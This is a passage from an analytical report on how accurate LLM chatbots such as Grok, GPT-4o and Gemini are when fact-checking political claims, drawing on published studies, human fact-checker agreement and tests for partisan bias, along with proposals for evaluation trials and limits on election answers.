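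Public fact-checking bots are the easiest use to restrict because a few companies run them. The argument about consent is also strongest for these bots, because their replies reach people who never asked for them. Restricting private chats would be more intrusive, less effective and harder to justify. If supporters of restriction dropped private chats from their position, they would lose little that they could have enforced.

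### Steps short of a full restriction

A trial with unpublished verdicts would measure the model's accuracy at the lowest risk. A platform would draw a random sample of the political posts that users are questioning that day. The model would check each post immediately, and the platform would store the verdict, sources and time of answer without showing them to anyone. A few weeks later, when more evidence had come out, professional fact-checkers would judge the same posts without seeing the model's verdicts. An outside body could then publish the false alarms and misses for each subject, with breaking news reported separately.

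The sample should come from users' questions, not newsrooms' choices, and it would need to be fairly large. If a model made no serious errors on 300 randomly chosen posts, its real rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. At Grok's volume of about 8,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 80 serious errors a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 posts without a serious error, which is expensive but affordable for a company that builds LLMs. Such a trial wouldn't show how readers respond.

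In a time-limited field trial, the platform would show verdicts on a random share of posts for a few months and compare what people share and believe about those posts and the rest, under a rule agreed beforehand for stopping early. This goes beyond the research-only position, since most readers would take part without agreeing to it. The original text of the AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, normally for up to six months and with the participants' informed consent. A trial could meet the consent condition with a panel of volunteers but not with a bot that replies in public threads. The Act also requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems, in operation by August 2027.

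Because a vote is final, a company could switch off public verdicts on political claims for the last two weeks of a campaign and keep the service open the rest of the year. But rumours are most urgent in those two weeks, and human checks are too slow to replace the bot. A narrower rule looks better. The bot would give no verdict of its own on when, where or how to vote, and would link to the election authority, which publishes the authoritative answer. This would take very little away from voters, and a wrong answer to one of these questions can make someone lose their vote.

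## How often the verdicts are wrong

Published accuracy figures for LLM fact-checkers on political claims range from about 20% to above 90%, and both extremes come from the same study. Most of the variation is due to how the researchers set up each test, especially what evidence the model could access.

### Fifteen models against PolitiFact

The most detailed comparison with professional verdicts comes from DeVerna and colleagues. They collected the claims that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and October 2024, took a random sample from each year, and dropped a few that caused technical errors, which left 6,137. They gave fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek each claim on its own, with the name of whoever made it, and the models either rated it on PolitiFact's scale or abstained. The paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026,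 but its newest model dates from March 2025, so the scores are for models now well behind the best ones.

| Model and evidence | Macro F1 | Same rating as PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory only | 0.26 | 27% |
| o1 (a reasoning model), memory only | 0.38 | 42% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, memory only | 0.32 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 29% |
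| GPT-4o with nine curated summaries | 0.90 | 86% |
| GPT-4o with web search and six curated summaries | 0.92 | 92% |

The standard models scored very poorly when answering from memory, with macro F1 between 0.14 and 0.32. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the test claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would have matched PolitiFact more often than GPT-4o did, although its macro F1 would have been only 0.08. The low scores suggest that the models had not memorised much of PolitiFact's archive, even though it had been online for years.

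Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did little better than standard models. Where they beat the comparable standard model, the average gain was 0.06, and one of Google's reasoning models did slightly worse than its standard counterpart. This makes sense because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as how many jobs a state added in 2014.

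Web search made a large difference for OpenAI's models and none for Google's. GPT-4o gained 0.50 and its smaller version 0.35, while both Gemini models scored lower with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it probably made little use of what it could have found. GPT-4o with search linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Much of its improvement therefore came from finding a verdict that a journalist had already published. (Its other sources were mostly credible and leaned left.)

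Models scored highest with curated retrieval, where the collection held PolitiFact's own verdict on nearly every claim in the test. When the software fetched six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time and usually came first. A model then only had to pick that summary and copy its rating, yet Meta's smallest model scored just 0.38 to 0.44.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, reports the gain as a 233% improvement in accuracy. That number is the average relative rise in macro F1, and it is so large mainly because the models scored so low when answering from memory. It is not a forecast for claims that nobody has checked. The 0.90 score is a good estimate of how well a strong model from early 2025 could judge a talking point that PolitiFact had already rated.

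Most of the errors made by the best-performing setup, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, were minor. It recognised only 64% of the claims rated Pants on Fire, and about 15% of the claims it called False had some other rating. Most of these errors were probably mix-ups between the two labels, and a reader who sees "False" instead of "Pants on Fire" still learns that the claim is wrong.

More worryingly, when the software failed to fetch the right article, the models often rated the claim anyway, although DeVerna and colleagues had told them to answer "Not Enough Information" if the summaries were irrelevant. There were too few of these cases to measure the problem precisely, but they are the closest the study came to testing new claims. DeVerna and colleagues say that they did not test breaking news and that performance there may be worse.

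### Grok against human fact-checkers

Most posts that people ask Grok about have never been professionally fact-checked, so its answers about them can't be scored against existing verdicts. Renault and colleagues therefore hired three professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version of Renault and colleagues' preprint, from September 2026, the comparison rests on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers on 57.9% of ratings, nearly the rate at which they agreed with one another (59.3%).

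The February version was less favourable to the bots. On its 100 posts, Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Renault and colleagues described the bots' shortfall as statistically significant. In the newer version, the gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because Grok agreed with them more but mainly because they agreed less with one another on the larger sample. With 188 posts, either percentage could easily be off by seven points. The newer result makes a very large gap between Grok-3 and a professional unlikely, but it can't establish that they are equally good.

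Grok and the fact-checker agreed 57.9% of the time, but Grok wasn't necessarily wrong the other 42%, since the fact-checker may have erred. Suppose, as a simplification, that every post is either true or false and that raters make mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers who agree 59.3% of the time would then each be right about 72% of the time, and a machine that agrees with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. Many real posts have no clear answer, but this rough calculation shows why "as good as the fact-checkers" is weaker praise than it sounds when the fact-checkers worked alone, without PolitiFact's panel of editors, and had to rate whatever users happened to question.

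In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had assessed. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were presumably milder mismatches, such as "true" against a mixed verdict. Wack and Warren found agreement of about 80% when they checked Grok's verdicts from early 2026 with Perplexity, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because they counted only posts on which Perplexity reached a clear judgement and reported Grok's mixed verdicts separately. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the mixed verdicts in their sample and rated the claim accurate in 100 of them, so Grok may often give mixed verdicts on posts that are true.

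A third way to check the verdicts is to compare them with Community Notes, which involve human judgement. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the first version of a preprint by Renault and colleagues, from December 2025. Of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading, the bots called 21% to 28% true. Wack and Warren's data from January and February 2026 give a similar rate. Grok gave a clear verdict on about 800 posts that later displayed a note calling them misleading, and a calculation from Wack and Warren's percentages suggests it had called roughly 20% of those true.

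Some of these were not really misses. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or side details, and did not dispute the central claim. Excluding those notes, the miss rate falls to about 12%. Grok could seldom have copied the notes, because very few were displayed before the first user asked Grok.

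Grok probably missed between one in eight and one in four of the false posts in these samples. The true miss rate for partisan claims could be higher, because displayed notes tend to go to posts that are false in a plain, checkable way.

### The first hours of a news event

LLM fact-checkers make far more mistakes about events that are still unfolding, such as the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which researches online disinformation, identified nearly 130,000 posts about the war among the roughly 450,000 that Grok published between 12 and 15 June. About half of those 130,000 concerned verification or misinformation. The study followed one fake in detail, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that the uploader presented as Tel Aviv's. More than 6.8 million people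 viewed it.

Users asked Grok about the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Its first reply, to the uploader, correctly called the footage "likely fabricated". But before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of its replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, and it supported some of the wrong ones by citing text that didn't appear in the video.

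An error rate based on one answer per claim would hide this problem. A researcher who asked Grok about the airport video once would probably have recorded a correct answer, but about a third of the people who asked before the note appeared got the wrong one.

Grok's replies became more accurate once the volunteers' note identifying the video as fake was up. The earliest screenshot that shows it was taken at 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note a minute later. Grok went on to use it 67 times to say that the video was fake, but still called the footage real in some replies.

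Another fake video from the same days showed buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing. Grok told several users that it appeared to be real, relying on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that Iran had attacked the city. But a report of an attack doesn't show that a particular video of it is real. Better web search wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake, because the articles were correct and the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

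Grok did better on a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies DFRLab examined, Grok said it couldn't verify the claim. That was the right answer, and it suggests that an LLM can withhold a verdict when a claim comes without evidence. The videos may have been harder to judge because they looked like evidence.

Full Fact found similar failures with newer models in 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

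The list of errors has 33 entries from before publication, and 27 of them concern pictures or video. Models took AI-generated images for photographs, mistook a video game clip for Israeli missile defence, and said that a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv. Grok made at least one mistake in 23 of the entries and ChatGPT in nine. In the second round of questions, the models corrected some errors and made new ones. Grok corrected a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then said that he wasn't the mayor.

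OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had queried the models through their APIs, which let programmers send questions directly to a model, and OpenAI said this differed from what people get in ChatGPT. It also said that giving the models links to social media posts instead of image files affected how the results should be interpreted. The point about images is fair for errors with pictures, because a model that can't open an image has to guess from the text around it.

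Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested it. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors, when many of the fact-checks were already online. Correct answers in that test don't show what Gemini would have told someone on the day the image appeared.

Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that LLMs have no stored information about current events and that he finds it troubling to use them for unfolding news. Web search only partly fills that gap, because much of what it finds in the first hours of a story may be speculation or copies of the false claim.

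Questions about fakes of this kind may be a small share of what people ask. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% of the queries Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. Full Fact's list is therefore strong evidence about a minority of the questions people ask on X, though that share probably grows during a war.

### Tests of election answers

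Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, news reports quoted error rates that sounded much worse. These rates come from tests in which people asked chatbots for information rather than a verdict on a claim. A general answer may contain a dozen or more factual statements, and researchers often count the whole answer as a failure if one of them is wrong.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported that nearly 36% of chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. The figure comes from Forum AI, which evaluates AI models with the help of experts in journalism, policy and intelligence. The article also quoted a 90% failure rate, but that figure includes answers that fell short on bias or choice of sources, so it doesn't measure factual errors alone.

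*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events, with web search available and each model set to reason at length. Software split every answer into separate verifiable claims, and an AI judge checked each claim, using the web where necessary. The results are for the models as of 10 May 2026 and cover all subjects, not only elections.

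| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

The average across the four models is about 29%, so election questions seem to be harder than the rest. The last column looks very different from the first. Even the weakest model got more than 95% of its individual claims right, but an answer with 17 claims is much more likely to contain an error than a single claim is to be wrong. Grok's claims were slightly more reliable than Claude's, but more of Grok's answers contained an error because they were longer.

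The exact figures are uncertain. When Wilde and colleagues had experts check a sample of claims, the experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge also tended to label claims false that the experts accepted. After a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disputed cases, Wilde and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the judge's "false" labels were correct or at least defensible, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the table shows. The judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that performed best, so it may have been less likely to flag mistakes that GPT-5.5 itself makes.

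Source quality was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude cited the most credible sources of the four models, by Forum AI's scoring, but was among the least accurate. GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors with clearly weaker sources. Readers who judge a chatbot's answer by the reputation of the outlets it links to could easily trust a wrong answer.

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Washington Post review of 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find its congressional district 48% of the time and gave the wrong district 22% of the time. If the second figure covers only guides that named a district, about 41% of the guides had the right one. ChatGPT also told a Missouri voter about a Senate race that wasn't taking place. The false information often came from other AI-generated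 websites.

These errors are serious for anyone who relies on the guide. But looking up a district requires matching an address to an official map, which a general chatbot may have no tool for. Failing at this task is weak evidence of whether the chatbot can check a governor's claim about unemployment. The results do support sending people to the election authority for questions about how and where to vote.

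Full Fact's later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of how chatbots handle ordinary questions. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and none of the models repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

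Some chatbots mistakenly presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a model changed its answer from one day to the next. A test that asks each question only once would not detect this. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate for political claims in general, but chatbots are also likely to get dates and local rules wrong when someone asks whether a politician has described a policy correctly.

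### Why the figures differ

The number of labels a model can choose from can greatly change its score. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and co-authors in which GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the only options were true and false. With all six ratings, it correctly labelled just 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones. Random guessing would match about half of the verdicts with two labels and a sixth with six. The two-label score is closer to what most readers want to know, though it doesn't show how well the model handles the many political claims that are partly true.

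Tests also differ in which claims they include, and most use claims already suspected of being false. Full Fact asked about claims that it was about to debunk. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how often chatbots repeat provably false claims. Such tests are good at counting misses, where a model accepts a false claim, but can hardly detect false alarms, where it rejects a true one. In Full Fact's list of 33 errors before publication, a model clearly rejected something accurate only about twice. In one case, Gemini called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. In the other, Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had made a promise about free prescriptions in Wales.

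Grok rates about half of the posts that people question as accurate, so false alarms could be as common as misses and would be just as misleading. The hired fact-checkers' ratings could in principle show how often Grok wrongly calls a post false, but the overall agreement rates combine both kinds of error. For the newer models, there seems to be no published false-alarm rate based on human verdicts and the mix of political claims that users ask about. This is probably the most important missing number for deciding on public use.

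DeVerna and colleagues found that the models did about equally well on PolitiFact claims from different years, which suggests that a claim's age matters little once somebody has checked it. Accuracy falls when the answer is not yet on the web, which can be true of a ten-year-old statistic that no one has looked into as well as a video posted an hour ago. Tests on archives of checked claims therefore overstate the accuracy of any model that can search the web.

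The same model can perform differently depending on how people reach it. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok reached through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot in X's threads did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. They used the same posts for both, so the difference probably came from the product around the model. A public bot has to answer within about a minute and may use a cheaper setting. For Grok, at least, the API's better results count against OpenAI's and Google's argument that API tests understate how well their products perform. A company could check whether this holds for its own chatbot by publishing results from the version the public uses.

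Newer models have not always been more reliable. NewsGuard reported in September 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Full Fact's trial offers weak evidence of progress since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a mistake in seven of the 33 entries, compared with ten for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it isn't clear that Full Fact put every question to all three.

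The tests that name their models include none released after May 2026, and the only ones that compare verdicts on political claims with those of professionals cover models from 2025 or earlier. Models released since the summer of 2026 are considerably more capable and are likely to make fewer mistakes with official statistics, voting records and the text of laws, where the evidence exists and the difficulty is finding and reading it. They may also be better at recognising AI-generated pictures. The improvement will probably be smaller for rumours that are an hour old, because even a stronger model can't check them until someone has reported what happened.

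## Claims on which people disagree

A stronger model will make fewer mistakes in finding and reading evidence. That helps less when informed people can read the same evidence and still reach different verdicts on a claim, as often happens in politics.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Sometimes the evidence is missing. In September 2020 PolitiFact rejected the claim that someone had altered the coronavirus, relying partly on researchers who said manipulation was impossible. It withdrew the fact-check on 17 May 2021 because the researchers' assertion had become more widely disputed, according to a PolitiFact note quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*. A reader who saw only the 2020 verdict couldn't tell whether scientists had ruled the idea out or had so far found nothing to support it.

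People sometimes disagree about a claim because they define a word differently. In July 2021, when Americans were arguing over Covid vaccine mandates, PolitiFact rated it Mostly True that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops. Vaccines didn't exist yet, but Washington had ordered variolation, an older method that deliberately gave people a mild infection. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, reported that ChatGPT rated the same claim False because there were no smallpox vaccines. The two ratings are based on the same history and differ only on whether variolation counts as vaccination, but a reader can't learn that from the labels alone.

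An accurate figure can still mislead. For example, it is true that nearly half of all unemployed people in Switzerland are foreigners. *Take (No) Chances* (Vziatysheva and Makhortykh, 2024) cites official figures of 47.2% for 2020 and 53.2% for the end of 2023, although foreigners make up only 27% of residents. Someone who hears the claim may conclude that a large share of foreigners are unemployed, but their unemployment rate was between 3.7% and 5.5% from 2020 to 2024. Rating the claim "true" would leave that impression uncorrected, but rating it "false" would be wrong because the number is correct.

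Finally, a value judgement can look like a factual claim, as in "Migration is detrimental to the Swiss economy." Economists can estimate the effects on output, wages, rents and tax revenue, but calling the overall effect detrimental requires deciding how much higher rents for tenants matter compared with, say, easier hiring for employers. Two people can accept every estimate and still disagree about the claim. If a checker marks it false, it presents its own weighting as a finding. The R Street Institute gives a plainer example, who was the best US president, which has no objective answer. PolitiFact avoids the problem by not checking opinions, but users can ask a chatbot about anything.

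One claim can raise several of these difficulties. The Swiss figures above count people registered at employment centres. The Federal Statistical Office also counts unemployed people who haven't registered, and by its count the foreign share has averaged about 45% over the past ten years. A politician who said at the end of 2023 that foreigners made up more than half of the unemployed would have been right by one official count and probably wrong by the other.

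### How often professionals agree

Professional fact-checkers face the same difficulties. Researchers have measured how often their verdicts match, and the results depend heavily on which claims they compare and how far apart two ratings can be and still count as a match.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a US site known for checking rumours. Among 22,349 articles from 2016 to August 2022, their software found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues then read the 228 mismatches:

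- In 98 cases, Snopes had used a more specific label than PolitiFact's scale allows, such as "Miscaptioned".
- In 59, the two newsrooms had focused on different parts of the claim.
- In 57, the claims turned out to differ in an important detail.
- In 13, Snopes had found no proof either way, while PolitiFact had called the claim false.
- In one, the verdicts really did conflict. The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to include any American.

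Snopes and PolitiFact conflicted on only one of 749 pairs of claims, but readers get different answers more often than that suggests. Excluding 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the two newsrooms gave identical ratings about 75% of the time. The other mismatches include disputes over missing evidence and over what a claim means. For example, both newsrooms found that members of Congress hadn't received the 21% pay rise described in a 2022 rumour, but Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

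Two studies compare PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of Half True or Mostly False. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) examined Donald Trump's first-term statements and found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and nearly complete agreement on whether it was false or misleading at all. But the Post's database held only statements that the Post had already judged false or misleading, so the study could hardly find cases where the Post accepted a statement that PolitiFact had rejected.

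Fact-checkers agree less on broad political questions. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared three US fact-checking sites on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in the questions they asked and the answers they gave. The sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism.

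In these studies, newsrooms had chosen what to check. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the situation of a bot that has to answer whatever people ask. Three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged, and called each one true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three agreed on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three gave different answers on 8.7%.

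By those numbers, any two of the fact-checkers would have agreed about 63% of the time, compared with roughly 41% if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random. They agreed less about politics, with a correlation between their ratings on a finer accuracy scale of 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the rest. The 63% is close to the 59.3% and 64.0% that Renault and colleagues found among the fact-checkers they hired to rate posts from X. Two professionals probably agree about six times in ten when each works alone on material that someone else has picked.

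### Is it sound to fact-check politics at all?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers misunderstand political facts. They objected to giving one rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the outcome is known. They said both practices assume that facts are never open to interpretation, so a fact-checker who disagrees with a politician must conclude that the politician is lying.

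In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and had given no numbers for some of their criticisms. Her own study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent, and she argued that they have an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception. Poynter (2017) explained that her consistency figures are higher than Lim's partly because she treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same. PolitiFact's editor thought that Lim had matched the two rating scales too rigidly.

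Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political outlook would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or causes.

Uscinski is right that fact-checkers could agree because they share the same politics. But anyone can look up whether congressional salaries have changed since 2009, so shared politics is a poor explanation for why two newsrooms both report that they haven't. His objection is strong for forecasts and causal claims, such as what the national debt will do to growth, and weak for quotations, voting records and official statistics. A newsroom can mostly limit itself to checking claims of the latter kind, but a public bot can do so only if its operator makes it decline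 some questions.

His point about agreement applies even more strongly to language models. A model may be repeating fact-checks from its training data, so its agreement with fact-checkers is not independent evidence that they are right.

AEI, a right-leaning think tank in Washington, goes further than Uscinski and argues that findings of "no evidence" or "misleading" are opinions rather than fact checks, since no human or AI can search everything. It has a point about "no evidence", which is a weaker conclusion than "false". But a finding of "misleading" can rest on facts if the checker states the wrong conclusion that people are likely to draw and gives the number that contradicts it. For example, the Swiss unemployment rate contradicts the conclusion people are likely to draw from the claim about foreigners.

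### What an error rate means when the judges differ

Grok-3 agreed with the hired fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. This could mean that Grok-3 did about as well as the human fact-checkers, or that the humans agreed too little for their judgments to establish that any fact-checker, human or AI, is reliable.

Allen and colleagues' study gives some reason to prefer the second interpretation. In it, 1,128 ordinary Americans also rated the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average rating of a politically balanced group of 12 matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. These groups may have judged quite well, since averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. But few people would let 12 laypeople who hadn't opened the article replace fact-checkers, even though the group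 would meet this standard.

Very different machines could also have an agreement rate of 58%. On Allen and colleagues' articles, a machine that always gave the majority verdict, or one of the three verdicts when all of them differed, would match a randomly chosen fact-checker about 80% of the time. A machine that matched 58% of the time might have agreed with every unanimous verdict and done badly on the disputed articles, in which case it could be useful to the public. But it would be dangerous if it had contradicted nearly half of the unanimous verdicts and sided with the majority on everything else.

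Researchers can distinguish a model's errors from disagreements among people by having several people judge each claim and scoring the unanimous claims separately. When Allen and colleagues did this for volunteers, groups of 26 classified 82.6% of the articles correctly if the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74.2% if they hadn't. A model that contradicts a unanimous verdict is probably wrong. When the judges disagree, any side the model picks will contradict at least one of them, so a better test is whether it explains the disagreement correctly.

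### Five models and three claims about Swiss migration

Vziatysheva and Makhortykh tested whether models change their verdicts to suit the person asking. They asked five models, from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, about three claims on foreigners and unemployment in Switzerland. Some prompts included an opinion about migration. In others, the user claimed to be a journalist at a left-leaning or right-leaning newspaper, or a voter who loved or hated a proposal to cap the population at ten million. Asking each question ten times produced 1,493 usable answers.

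| Claim | Reference verdict | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly half of all foreigners are unemployed | False | 100% |
| At least half of unemployed foreigners come from outside the EU | False | 71.2% |
| Nearly half of all unemployed people are foreigners | True | 10.2% |
| All three | | 60.4% |

The overall score of 60.4%, often the headline number, mostly reflects the choice of claims. With two true claims and one false one, the same models might have scored below 50%. The 10.2% score on the true claim matters more, because it means the models usually rejected an accurate statistic. Three of the five models never accepted it. In 68.6% of the wrong answers on this claim, the model gave no alternative figure, and the rest usually put the share between 20% and 33%. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh suggest that the figure may have been rare in the training data, or that its frequent use against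 immigrants may have affected the verdict.

The political lean of the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 62.9% with a right-leaning prompt, 60.7% with a left-leaning one and 58.3% with a neutral one. Every model rejected the first claim whatever opinion the prompt contained, which is encouraging. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the models nearly always repeated their answer when asked again, so the 1,493 answers amount to only about 150 separate observations.

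Combined accuracy is also a poor measure of flattery. A model that flattered an opponent of immigration would answer "true" more often on all three claims. Its accuracy would rise on the true claim and fall on the false ones, so its combined accuracy might hardly change.

The role in the prompt affected accuracy more than the opinion did. Accuracy was 53.7% for prompts with the journalist role and 68.4% for those with the voter role, perhaps because the voter prompts named a specific proposal. The models dated from 2024 and had modest ability, and current ones would probably find the Swiss statistics.

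### Do the verdicts lean to one side?

A voter who opposes immigration may well suspect political bias when a chatbot rejects that true claim. Two larger studies offer evidence on whether such suspicions are justified, and both found an asymmetry.

DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's models with web search mostly cited reliable, left-leaning sources, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact's site. They measured a site's lean by who had shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so "left-leaning" means its links were more popular with Democrats, not that its articles were slanted. The most-cited sources included the Associated Press, CNN and the websites of the Senate and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

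Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. These rates alone don't show whether a bot is biased. If a bot marks 60 of 100 Republican posts and 40 of 100 Democratic posts inaccurate, it may be biased, or its ratings of those 200 posts may be correct.

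There are at least four explanations, and each one has a test.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is harsher on one party's politicians | Give it identical claims under a Republican's name and a Democrat's name | The verdict changes with the name |
| The sources it finds favour one side | Have it judge the same claims again using only official records, then only a politically balanced set of outlets | The gap between the parties shrinks |
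| One party's posts in the sample are false more often | Have a politically balanced panel judge the posts without seeing who wrote them | The panel finds the same gap, and the bot's false alarms are equally common for both parties |
| Users question different kinds of posts from each party | Have the bot check a random sample of each party's posts | The gap differs from the one among questioned posts |

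DeVerna and colleagues gave the models the speaker's name with every claim, and could easily repeat the experiment without it to test whether the name affects the verdicts. Changing or removing names wouldn't reveal whether a model is harsher on one party's favourite subjects. To test for that, researchers would need pairs of claims that distort official figures by the same amount in opposite political directions.

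Abels's 2023 test of ChatGPT happened to include one such pair. Both claims were invented quotations, one attributed to Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and the other to Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, and PolitiFact had rated both False. ChatGPT found no record of either, yet called the Harris quotation "categorically" false and refused to rate the Greene one. This difference proves little, because ChatGPT sometimes gave different ratings for the same question. A proper test would need hundreds of pairs and several attempts at each.

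The panel has to be balanced between the parties because, in Allen and colleagues' study, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more often. Democrats may have judged the articles better, or the fact-checkers may have leaned Democratic. Choosing a panel made up mostly of either party's supporters would mean assuming one of these explanations is correct.

The way posts reach a checker also affects the results. On X, both Republicans and Democrats asked the bots more often about Republicans' posts. On Community Notes, by contrast, people who request notes disproportionately target Democratic posts, while the contributors who write notes more often annotate Republican ones, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). *Request a Note* (2025) also found that contributors were more likely to annotate posts from right-leaning accounts and from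 accounts with more exposure to misinformation, and suggests that they may prefer posts that are easier to assess.

Unequal rates of false claims probably explain a good part of the gap in verdicts. Grok and Perplexity both show a gap in the same direction, even though they come from different companies and Republicans are much likelier than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats are likelier to ask Perplexity. A quirk of one model wouldn't produce that. Shared sources could, because both bots search much the same web. DeVerna and colleagues' data don't rule this out, and they leave open whether the lean in citations comes from the models and their search tools or from a real link between publishers' accuracy and their political lean. Until someone tests these explanations, companies that call their checkers neutral and politicians who call them rigged are guessing.

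### Answers without a verdict

A fact-checker doesn't have to choose a label. FactCheck.org, a long-established US site, has no true-to-false scale, and its editors call statements taken out of context "misleading" or "potentially misleading" rather than false, according to the American Press Institute. A chatbot has even more freedom because it can write a different kind of answer for each kind of dispute.

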